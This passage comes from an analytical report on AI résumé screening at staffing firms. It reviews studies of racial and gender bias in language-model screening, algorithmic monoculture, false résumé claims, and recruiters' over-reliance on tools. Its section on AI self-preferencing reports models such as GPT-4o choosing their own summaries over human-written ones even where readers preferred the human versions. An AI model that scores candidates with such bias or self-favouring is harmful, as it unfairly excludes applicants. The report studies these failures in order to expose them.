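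A simple prompt can also fail to reveal a bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash could look unbiased until the prompt contained realistic details, such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% by race or gender, and in one test the gap reached 11% in favour of Black candidates. The job orders that staffing firms receive are full of such details. Gao and colleagues gave their models little more than the firm, job title, location and date, and Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, so their reassuring results may not hold for a real job order.

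The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran more than 360,000 randomised résumés through models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the models scored Black men lower and favoured Black women, a pattern that a test of race alone could miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. Adding a name lowered a Gemini model's score for an underqualified candidate, whichever race the name suggested, but raised a Claude model's score for a well-qualified one. If a firm or its supplier changes models, the firm can't assume that an earlier audit still applies.

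The simplest remedy for bias linked to names is to remove them before scoring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five recent models favoured women on Japanese résumés and that removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. But group differences can arise without names. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million real applications processed by the supplier pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. The supplier's models scored online games instead of résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, a gap too small to prompt scrutiny under the usual US test of adverse impact. But 10.6% of individual positions failed that test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications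 from Black applicants. A staffing firm whose supplier presents one set of figures for all its customers should therefore ask for figures by position.

A recruiter who sees only the candidates who passed can't detect any of this. If half of 300 applicants had distinctively Black names, about three of them would miss out on a phone call because of a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's, and the short list would look normal. Reading the rejected résumés wouldn't be enough either, because the recruiter can't tell from one résumé what score it would have received under another name. The firm needs to compare pass rates by group over many job orders, or run its own test by scoring the same résumés under different names.

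Names may also affect what a recruiter reads about the candidates who pass screening. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million candidate summaries from four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely stable but the evaluative wording varied slightly, with the largest differences at the extremes. A recruiter can check a summary's facts against the résumé, but she has no second summary to compare its tone with.

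### Does the tool prefer résumés written by AI?

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their résumés, and the screening tool may run on the same model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Each model tested wrote a new summary for the top of each résumé, leaving the jobs, education and skills unchanged, and then picked the stronger of its own summary and the original. Both summaries described the same person, so only the writing could make a difference.

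Their measure is the rate at which the model picks its own text minus the rate at which it picks the alternative. A model that picks its own summary 91 times out of 100 and the human one nine times has a gap of 82 points. That was GPT-4o's result after the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other signs of writing quality. LLaMA 3.3-70B scored 79 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 72, while the smaller Mistral-7B scored only 28. (Pagan and colleagues quote the range of 67 to 82 for the larger models as the percentage of cases in which a model prefers its own text, which understates the effect.)

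The model's version may have been better in ways the adjustment missed, so Xu and colleagues also had people compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 chose their own text even in cases where the readers preferred the human version. This check is weaker than the main result because it used only 18 readers, each judging 30 pairs. Applicants who ask a model to improve their own summary also benefit. Their advantage was generally smaller than with a complete rewrite, but it was still above 90 points for some models.

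When both summaries came from AI, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own somewhat more often, but GPT-4o more often chose DeepSeek-V3's. For candidates, using any AI therefore seems to matter more than guessing which model the firm uses. Xu and colleagues simulated short lists for 24 occupations and found that candidates who used the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries. The differences were largest in sales and accounting.

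These figures probably overstate the effect in a staffing firm. The models in the paired test saw two summaries, with no job order or work history, so they had little besides style to judge. Pagan and colleagues had nine models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score cover letters that eleven models had written for the same candidates. When the evaluators saw only the letter, they scored the most favoured model's letters 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12. Self-preference was also modest, at 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and almost zero for Claude Haiku 4.5.

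Small differences still matter near a cut-off. In the worst case Pagan and colleagues found, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a free model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because the two groups used different writing tools. Roughly another two would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same tool, because adding a letter changes the scores.

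Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or AI had written the text cut the gap from 79 to 30 points for LLaMA 3.3-70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Letting two small models vote alongside the large one worked better, leaving gaps of 23 to 30. But this may not reflect better judgement, because two models voting at random would also halve the gap by often outvoting the large one. A firm should check that such a panel still recognises good candidates before relying on it.

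The recruiter might notice that the résumés that passed all sound alike, but she wouldn't know whether all the applicants had used AI or the tool had dropped those who hadn't. To find out, she would have to look among the screened-out candidates for people with the right experience and a plain or clumsy summary. The firm can also create the problem itself if recruiters save AI-polished résumés in the database after a submission, because those candidates may have an advantage the next time the tool searches it.

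### Can one tool reject the same person everywhere?

Suppose two clients each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, someone who applies to both has a 16% chance of two rejections (0.4 × 0.4). If both use the same model with the same cut-off and information, they reject the same people, and the chance is 40%. With different models from one supplier, the chance is likely to be between 16% and 40%.

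Bommasani and colleagues, at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, could follow applicants across 156 employers because pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone several times. On average, the models didn't recommend 41.8% of applications. If every position rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴), and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten (0.418¹⁰). The actual figures were 10% and 4%.

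This is only a rough comparison, since rejection rates differ between positions. Bommasani and colleagues' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and people were still rejected from every position they applied to more often than it predicts, however many applications they made. The 4% is just 21 or so of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, while the 10% is about 3,600 people.

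Rejection by every employer doesn't necessarily mean that the tool was wrong about an applicant. A weak candidate will often fail at several employers even if each decides separately and well. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compare their results with a study in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and rejection by every employer was about as common as chance would predict. But those researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary more, so some of the repeated rejection in the pymetrics data may reflect differences in ability.

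A simulation is better evidence that many of these people were suitable for some job. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 models, and each got at least 52 recommendations. When the simulation limited applicants to positions related to the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

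*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much this matters, arguing that passing the screen is often of little use to a candidate who doesn't get the job. That may be true when an employer is filling a single position. At a staffing firm, passing still has some value, because the recruiter may remember the candidate for the next job.

A staffing firm can produce the same pattern by itself. It often runs one tool over one database for all its clients, so a parsing error that hides someone's last job can exclude her from dozens of job orders. No client would see the pattern, and neither would a recruiter who sees only passed candidates. But the firm is in a better position than any single employer to find it. Its own records can show who has repeatedly fallen below the cut-off for jobs that match their experience, and a recruiter could begin with those résumés. (The firm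 would learn nothing this way about rejections at rival agencies that use the same supplier.)

### Can false claims get a candidate through?

False or embellished résumés mostly lead the tool to pass people it should have screened out. Robert Half (2026), a large American staffing firm, reported that 65% of more than 2,000 US hiring managers surveyed in November 2025 thought the surge in applications, many of them AI-enhanced, had made skills harder to verify. Among HR leaders, 67% said reviewing AI-generated applications had slowed hiring, and 20% reported delays of more than two weeks.

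Robert Half has a commercial interest in these results because it sells staffing services, and the same announcement reports that 67% of respondents use staffing firms and that 89% find them effective against AI-related hiring problems. It also warns that AI tools sometimes invent or embellish work history, but gives no figure for how often. The survey is therefore decent evidence that employers find checking harder, but a poor guide to how many applicants make false claims. The survey mentioned earlier, in which most hiring executives had detected fabricated credentials after initial screening, is more direct evidence of false claims, though it counts executives rather than résumés.

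A tool that scores only text cannot verify a claim such as "current forklift licence". If the job order requires a licence, an applicant who invents one scores the same as one who has it. Echoing the job advertisement can also help. When Pagan and colleagues looked at which features of a cover letter raised its score, similarity to the advertisement had the largest effect, nearly three times that of readability, which came second. The applicant may not intend to deceive, since a model asked to tailor a résumé can add a false skill without the applicant noticing. Xu and colleagues let their models rewrite only the summary, partly because the models might have introduced errors in other sections.

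Of the four failures, a recruiter who sees only passed candidates has a fair chance of catching only this one. She can ask the candidate to describe the work, check the licence or call a former employer. But false claims also displace honest candidates. If the tool passes the top 15 and five of them have made false claims, the honest candidates ranked 16th to 20th have lost their places, and she will find them only if she also looks further down the list.

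Suspicion also seems to hurt honest applicants. Greenhouse found that almost 90% of hirers had probably turned away genuine applications. The tool may mark down a summary that an applicant wrote themselves, and a recruiter may distrust one that AI polished.

A few employers have started looking for the candidates their tools miss. IT Brew reports that the cybersecurity company Huntress has people check low matches as well as top ones. The consultancy West Monroe spent six months comparing an AI sourcing tool from Gem with its own manual selection. The tool left out candidates whom the human reviewers preferred, and the two companies adjusted it together. The reviewers' preference doesn't prove that those candidates were better, but West Monroe found the disagreement only because it had also selected candidates manually.

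## Do recruiters catch the tool's mistakes?

A recruiter catches a screening tool's mistake when she correctly overrides it. Researchers can easily count overrides, but they seldom know which candidates were suitable, so most studies show only whether people follow the tool. The common worry is that people accept the tool's output without enough checking, which is called over-reliance or automation bias. Recruiters at a Danish agency often departed from their tool, but Americans in an online experiment mostly followed theirs, even when it favoured one race.

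### What recruiters at Jobindex changed

Jobindex runs Denmark's largest job portal and also works as a recruitment agency. For each vacancy, a recruiter chooses about 15 to 25 people to contact from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, the recruiter has first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by a matching model. She can work through the list or skip it, and can search the database herself in either case.

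Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex recruiters completed over 27 months, from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters used the list on 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it on the other 21,695. (Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data, so an outside check would be welcome.)

Their measure is a parity ratio, a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's:

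ratio = P(selected | woman) / P(selected | man)

A ratio of 1 means women and men are equally likely to be chosen. If recruiters contact ten of every 1,000 men in the database and eight of every 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.8.

| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the tool's list, all jobs | 0.699 |
| People recruiters contacted when they skipped the list | 0.813 |
| People recruiters contacted when they used the list | 0.854 |
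| Of these, people they took from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, people they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

If the recruiter contacted 20 people for a job, "top of the tool's list" means the first 20 names. Jobindex would therefore have got 0.699 by letting the tool contact candidates without a recruiter.

The best evidence that recruiters corrected something comes from the jobs where they used the list. On those jobs, the ratio was 0.710 at the top of the list and 0.791 among the candidates recruiters contacted from it. Both figures come from the same jobs and lists, so the improvement must come from the recruiters' choices. Their selection also became more balanced as they looked more closely. Among listed candidates, the ratio was 0.650 for those whose summaries they saw, 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened, and 0.791 for those they contacted.

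Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that more scrutiny leads to fairer choices. That may well be true, but they couldn't test it by varying the amount of scrutiny. They also suggest that the ratios vary from month to month partly because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time per job in busy periods. Deliberate balancing is a less likely explanation, because Jobindex hides names, photos, birth dates and gender in the search results.

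It is harder to say whether the tool made the recruiters fairer. Kaya and Bogers think it did, because the ratio was 0.854 with the list and 0.813 without it, and they call the combination "more than the sum of its parts". But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job looked, and the ratio varies widely by industry. Among people contacted, it was 0.59 for those with CVs in the electrician category and 2.43 for medical secretaries. If recruiters skipped the list more often for the building trades, that alone would lower their ratio without it.

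The study's figures suggest that something like this happened. Recruiters don't influence the tool's list, yet the top of the list had a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters used it and 0.699 on all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it. The two sets of jobs differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter made a choice, and the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 is only 0.041. (The paper's text gives this gap as 0.063, which is the gap between 0.813 and 0.876.) Most of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with the tool could come from the mix of jobs.

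Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking through the recommendations influences how recruiters search afterwards, which could explain the 0.876 for later searches. But recruiters could also get this result without changing how they search, because once they have contacted the most obvious men from a list that leans towards men, they will find relatively more women among the people who are left.

Gender parity doesn't measure accuracy either. The main ratios cover everyone with a CV online, whatever their occupation, so a perfect recruiter wouldn't necessarily reach 1. Occupation can't explain the whole shortfall, since women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 job categories when the comparison was made within each category. But the ratios don't show whether a particular woman whom the tool ranked low was right for the job, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired. The share of candidates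 who replied positively had almost no relation to the parity ratio, so contacting a more balanced group didn't seem to reduce interest.

### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave people much less room to depart from the software in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and got 1,526 usable choices from 528 people. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the résumés were about equally good. Two were from White men and two were from men of one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic depending on the participant. The fifth was from someone who had applied for the wrong kind of job.

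The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves, which let them control the bias. Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other. With no recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured White candidates about half the time.

Participants followed the bias in the recommendations, resisting a little only when the recommendations were completely one-sided. In the moderate condition, which copied the preferences of real matching models, the recommendations for high-status jobs such as construction manager favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed the bias, the figures were 26% and 25%. In the severe condition, the simulated tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the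 other, and participants favoured the recommended group in 85% to 91% of cases.

These results don't quite show that people approve bad candidates, because the four good candidates were about equally qualified and following the recommendation didn't lower the quality of the choice. Each participant also saw the severe bias only once. A single recommendation of two qualified White men looks reasonable, and a participant would need to see many such recommendations to notice the bias. A recruiter looking at a single short list likewise has no obvious mistake to catch, so this kind of bias can get past even a careful reviewer.

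The simulated tool never recommended the unqualified fifth candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would catch such an obvious error. Some participants picked him anyway. Wilson and colleagues had to discard 345 of 2,300 choices (15%) for this reason, which suggests that not everyone was reading closely. Participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes and had no client to answer to. A professional recruiter has more reason to be careful, although participants who had hired people before did no better than the rest.

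Only a few things seemed to weaken the effect. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone connects, for example, White faces with high status. Employers often use these tests in bias training. Taking the test first was associated with choosing up to 13% more candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job, but none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant. Less helpfully, participants who took it first also chose Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs. These results only weakly support buying more bias training.

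Recognising the bias may help more. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only 4% on average when the bias followed the familiar pattern of White men for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, but by 49% when it ran the other way. Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on the recommendations once they noticed the bias. This is a problem for staffing firms because newer models often have small biases in directions that recruiters wouldn't expect.

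### Overrides that were right and overrides that were wrong

To know whether an override was correct, a researcher needs the right answer for each candidate. Dell'Acqua had those answers in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* because he built job applications from the records of an international test of adult skills, which showed how well each applicant had done in mathematics. He hired 181 freelance recruiters to decide which applicants for a software job to interview, based on mathematical ability alone. The experiment dates from 2022 or earlier, before recruiters had ChatGPT, but people still cite it as proof that good AI makes recruiters careless.

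Each recruiter assessed 44 applications. The first four came without AI help, and the next eight were practice with the tool, with feedback after each decision. The remaining 32 counted towards the results. One group had a tool that was right about 85% of the time, another had one that was right about 75% of the time, a third had a nearly perfect tool, and a fourth had none. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their tool was and paid a bonus for accuracy.

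Recruiters without a tool spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the tool that was 85% accurate spent slightly less, and those with the 75% accurate tool spent about 30 seconds. Recruiters followed the more accurate tool on 74% of applications and the less accurate one on 53%. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". But it had little effect on how often recruiters were right, which was 72% of the time without a tool, 74% with the more accurate tool and 75% with the less accurate one. The difference between the two tools could easily be chance. It approached statistical significance only when he weighted each decision by the recruiter's confidence (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

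Economist-style headline results aside, these figures also allow a rough answer to whether recruiters catch mistakes. Take 100 applicants and the better tool, which is right about 85 of them. If recruiters follow it on 74 and end up right about 74, they must have overridden about eight of its 15 mistakes, along with about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. They caught half the errors and introduced more than twice as many new ones. (The same arithmetic for the worse tool has recruiters catching 24 of its 25 mistakes. That is hard to believe of people who were wrong about more than a quarter of applicants on their own, so these estimates shouldn't carry much weight.)

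In the critical blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) concludes that the firm should remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this. The better tool alone would have been right 85% of the time. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but hiring is rarely so simple. The recruiters in the experiment had one measurable criterion and could not talk to anyone. A staffing recruiter can ask whether the candidate still wants the job, and the tool may have been wrong about what the client needs.

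Collins also doubts that the main result would replicate. The instructions for the two tools differed in several ways besides the accuracy figure. For instance, they described the firm as "very pleased" with one tool's candidates and "pleased" with the other's, so it isn't clear which difference the recruiters reacted to. He has more confidence in the finding about time and effort.

No direct replication of Dell'Acqua's experiment seems to have appeared. The HBS AI Institute, where he is a fellow, still counts it as foundational research. Later work supports the broader concern about over-reliance but doesn't test his claim that worse AI can be better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which isn't about hiring, one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but the change on questions it had got wrong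 was too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing the model's output led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort, and Dell'Acqua's paper includes a small model of when a recruiter will bother. The tool gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and *a* is the tool's precision. At *a* = 1 the score is useless, and as *a* grows it becomes nearly certain. If a share *p* of all candidates is suitable, a recruiter who sees the score *s* should put the chance that this candidate is suitable at

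P = *p* *s*^(*a*−1) / [*p* *s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*)(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)]

In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to her. A check always reveals the truth but reduces her payoff by *C*, which is less than a half. She therefore checks only when *P* lies between *C* and 1−*C*, and otherwise follows the tool.

Suppose half the candidates are suitable and each check carries a penalty of 0.1. With *a* = 2, the tool alone would be right 75% of the time. The recruiter checks 80% of candidates, and together they get 1 in 100 wrong. With *a* = 3, the tool alone would be right 87.5% of the time, but the recruiter checks only 41% of candidates and together they get about 1.6 in 100 wrong, so the better tool leads to slightly worse decisions. If the tool improves much further, errors fall again because it makes so few. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real checks aren't perfect, but thinks the same tension would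 remain.

Time pressure does more damage than a better tool in this model. If a deadline doubles the burden of a check to 0.2, the recruiter with the 75% tool checks 60% of candidates instead of 80%, and errors rise from one in 100 to four in 100. The model also suggests why nobody reads the rejected résumés. In the earlier example, 20 of the 285 screened-out applicants (about 7%) were suitable. If the burden of a check is 0.1, a recruiter who knows only that percentage will open none of their résumés, because each is very probably a waste of her time.

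*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people supervise AI agents. Participants said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said he was in control and had chosen to pay less attention because the task didn't deserve more. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. An unsuitable candidate who embarrasses a staffing recruiter in front of a client can make her more careful too, but she gets no such warning when the tool drops a good candidate.

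Even a recruiter who reads carefully can add very little if she relies on the same information as the tool. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines how much a person's information overlaps with the AI's. It also examines correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same facts. If the tool gives a résumé a high score because it lists ten years in logistics, and the recruiter is impressed by the same ten years, she may treat the score as independent confirmation, even though both judgments rest on one line of text that could be false. A phone call gives her information the tool never had, and the paper finds that even imperfect human judges gain from AI help when the overlap is low.

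### Do recruiters know how much the tool decides?

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. All had used generative AI in hiring, from ChatGPT to specialised tools that analyse interviews. They generally believed they kept the final say, and many said AI made no decisions or did only low-level tasks.

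Surati and colleagues think this picture is incomplete. They call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it helped to define the job's requirements, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. AI had therefore shaped much of what the recruiter saw before she made any decision. This differs from following a recommendation, because a recruiter might reject the tool's top-ranked candidate and feel independent while still judging him against requirements that AI helped to define. For example, if Procom's prompt produces a wrong expected answer from a job order, a recruiter who relies on that answer will repeat the mistake in her review.

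The recruiters often hadn't chosen this arrangement. Management had told some to use AI, and others felt they needed it to keep up with competitors or with applicants who used it. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues also found signs of deskilling, especially among junior recruiters, and of recruiters falling back on "vibe checks" because they trusted applications less. If juniors never learn to judge a résumé without AI, a firm will eventually have reviewers who can't tell when the tool is wrong.

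Interviews can reveal what recruiters believe, but they are weak evidence of how much AI changed their decisions. The sample was small and excluded recruiters who didn't use generative AI, and three participants withheld details because of company policy. Wilson and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the idea that people misjudge their own independence. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them to a considerable extent. When the simulated tool favoured only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45% less likely to favour White candidates than they had been without recommendations. Recruiters' claims that they ignore the fit score are therefore not enough to establish that they do.

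### Choosing from a list or searching beyond it

The Danish recruiters were professionals and most of Wilson and colleagues' participants were not, which probably explains part of the difference in results. It can't explain the whole difference, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters were also professionals and they followed the better tool three times out of four. The visible names also matter, because they showed participants in the American experiment each candidate's apparent race, whereas Jobindex kept names out of its search results.

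The larger difference is in what people could do. Participants in the American experiment had four minutes to review five résumés and couldn't ask for more. Jobindex recruiters looked at about 106 candidates per job on average and could search the whole database. The combined ratio of 0.854 is much closer to the 0.876 for their own searches than to the 0.791 for the tool's list, which suggests that even when recruiters used the list, they found roughly three-quarters of the people they contacted by searching. Their choices from the list were more balanced than the tool's ranking, but less balanced than the people they found themselves.

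A staffing recruiter under time pressure is usually more like the American participants than the Jobindex recruiters. If the tool has passed 15 candidates and a client wants three by the afternoon, the quickest way to finish is to choose among the 15. Unlike the participants in either experiment, she has the advantage of being able to phone candidates, but she will phone only those 15. She resembles a Jobindex recruiter only when the 15 are inadequate or her firm gives her time to look further.

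A recruiter who runs her own search may still miss a candidate the tool scored too low, depending on how she searches. Jobindex recruiters used an ordinary search engine with keywords and filters, and no AI ranked the results. At a staffing firm, the search box may run on the same matching model that produced the list. If that model gave a candidate a low score because it processed the résumé incorrectly, a second search with it will probably rank the candidate near the bottom again.

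## Does combining recruiters with AI lead to better hires?

The Jobindex study couldn't show whether recruiters' more balanced choices were also better ones. Four other studies followed candidates further, to the final interview, the job offer or the first months of work. In all four, hiring improved when a firm added AI or an automated test to recruiters' existing process. There is much less evidence that recruiters improve hiring by overruling a good tool, and the two older studies suggest that doing so often makes it worse.

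### Giving recruiters an AI interview to read

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, an online recruitment platform. The platform's AI interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions based on their answers, and sets a short coding task for technical jobs. The recruiter then gets a report that grades each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

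In one experiment, researchers advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants completed an AI interview, which produced a report on each of them. A random half of these candidates went to recruiters who couldn't see the report and had only the résumé and a Resume Score, which measures how well the résumé's keywords match the job. Both groups of recruiters picked finalists. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists and passed or failed each one, without knowing which had been chosen with the report. About 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

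The other experiment tested the AI interview in an ordinary hiring process. Of 34,493 applicants for a junior software job, 8,957 went straight to a recruiter and 25,536 were first invited to the AI interview. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. The hiring manager, who again didn't know which group each finalist came from, passed 12 from the conventional process and 19 from the process with AI. The difference is 20 percentage points, but only seven people. When Aka and colleagues reshuffled the group labels at random, they got a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics makes the result look stronger, but 70 people is a small sample for that adjustment. The experiment with four jobs is better evidence because both sets of recruiters chose from similar candidates.

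In both experiments, the AI interviewed candidates, recruiters drew up the short list, and the hiring manager decided who passed. Software never picked the finalists by itself, so the results can't show whether recruiters improved on the AI's own ranking. They also don't show that résumé scoring works, since recruiters had the Resume Score with or without the report. If anything, the results are evidence against relying on the score. Recruiters who saw the report chose finalists whose Resume Scores averaged about 5.6 points below the other group's average of 92, and more of those finalists passed. In effect, these recruiters overrode the résumé score because they had seen evidence of skill.

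The report helped partly because résumés were unreliable. In the larger experiment, 21% of the people who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill on their résumés that the AI then graded "Not Familiar". An outside developer who checked 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings, and the AI was more lenient than the developer in all seven disagreements.

The gains are probably smaller for experienced candidates. Aka and colleagues used micro1's past data to test how well a statistical model could predict who would pass the final interview. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random candidate who passed above a random one who failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the AI's grades raised AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1,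 and the study had no data on how anyone performed after being hired.

AI interviews can also harm candidates, and possibly the firm. In the larger experiment, 19,133 people, three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview, didn't complete it. Recruiters could still shortlist them but didn't consider them. Many were presumably suitable, because dropping out had no clear connection with a person's predicted chance of passing once the researchers accounted for résumé quality and background. According to Aka and colleagues, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring a recorded interview assessed by AI cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and that it deterred women and the most qualified applicants the most.

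Aka and colleagues estimate that recruiters spent 82 hours instead of 160 filling the 35 interview slots, assuming that they worked through applications in batches of 200. The applicants spent about 4,170 hours on AI interviews, or 53 hours for every hour that a recruiter saved.

### An experiment at a recruitment outsourcing firm

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) comes closest to studying a staffing firm. It was conducted in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment outsourcing company that was hiring customer service staff for 43 client accounts. PSG's applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so its recruiters have to work quickly. The recruiters decide who gets an offer, and the client then runs its own checks and trains the new worker. This resembles high-volume temporary staffing more than permanent placement.

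The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications from March to June 2025 to three groups. Recruiters were to interview 13,557 of the applicants, an AI voice agent was to interview 40,103, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview took a standard test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

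| Share of all applicants assigned | Recruiter interviews | AI interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

AI interviews raised offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. For every 1,000 applicants, that means about ten more offers, ten more starts and eight more people still at work a month later.

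Of the people who started a job, 82% were still there after a month, whether they had been interviewed by a recruiter (626 of 763) or by AI (2,172 of 2,653). The AI interviews got more people into jobs but didn't make them more likely to stay. This is still a good result, because a firm that hires more people from the same pool might expect the extra ones to be worse. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the productivity of the people hired didn't decline.

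The AI agent seems to have helped mainly by being consistent. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters were also much more likely to end an interview early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough. Recruiters gave applicants higher scores after AI interviews than after their own, and this generosity may explain some of the extra offers. But 73% of the people who accepted offers after an AI interview started the job, compared with 69% after a human one. If recruiters had only become more lenient, the share who started should have been lower after AI interviews.

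The company's own recruiters hadn't expected this result. In a survey, only 15% predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers, and 48% predicted worse retention. This is a small reason for caution about relying on recruiters' impressions to decide whether a tool works.

The experiment can't show what human review is worth, because a recruiter reviewed every candidate before an offer, whichever group the candidate was in. It doesn't test résumé screening either, since the company did little screening before the interview. It did reject some online applicants on an automatic "engagement score", which depends on how much detail they gave when they applied, and nobody checked whether those people were suitable. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, also cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type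 of job. They probably carry over well to a staffing firm that fills call centres, and poorly to one that places finance directors. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.)

Applicants could book AI interviews sooner, but recruiters took about twice as long to review them as interviews led by people, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A recruiter who has just talked to someone for 15 minutes doesn't need to read the transcript, so using AI spares her the conversation but gives her more to review.

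### Managers who hired against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied what happens when people can set aside a recommendation. It used data from 15 firms hiring for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs, where half of all workers left within about 99 days. The firms had introduced an online test of skills, personality and reasoning that graded applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the grade but could hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, so the grades evidently contained useful information.

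Hoffman and colleagues then counted "exceptions", in which a manager hired someone with a lower grade while someone with a higher grade from the same pool went unhired. If *Y* and *R* are the yellow and red applicants hired, and *g* and *y* the green and yellow applicants left over, then

exception rate = [*Y* × *g* + *R* × (*g* + *y*)] / the most exceptions possible in that pool

Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over six greens, which counts as six exceptions. The maximum would be 50, if the manager hired five yellows over all ten greens, so the exception rate is six out of 50, or 12%. The actual average was 22%.

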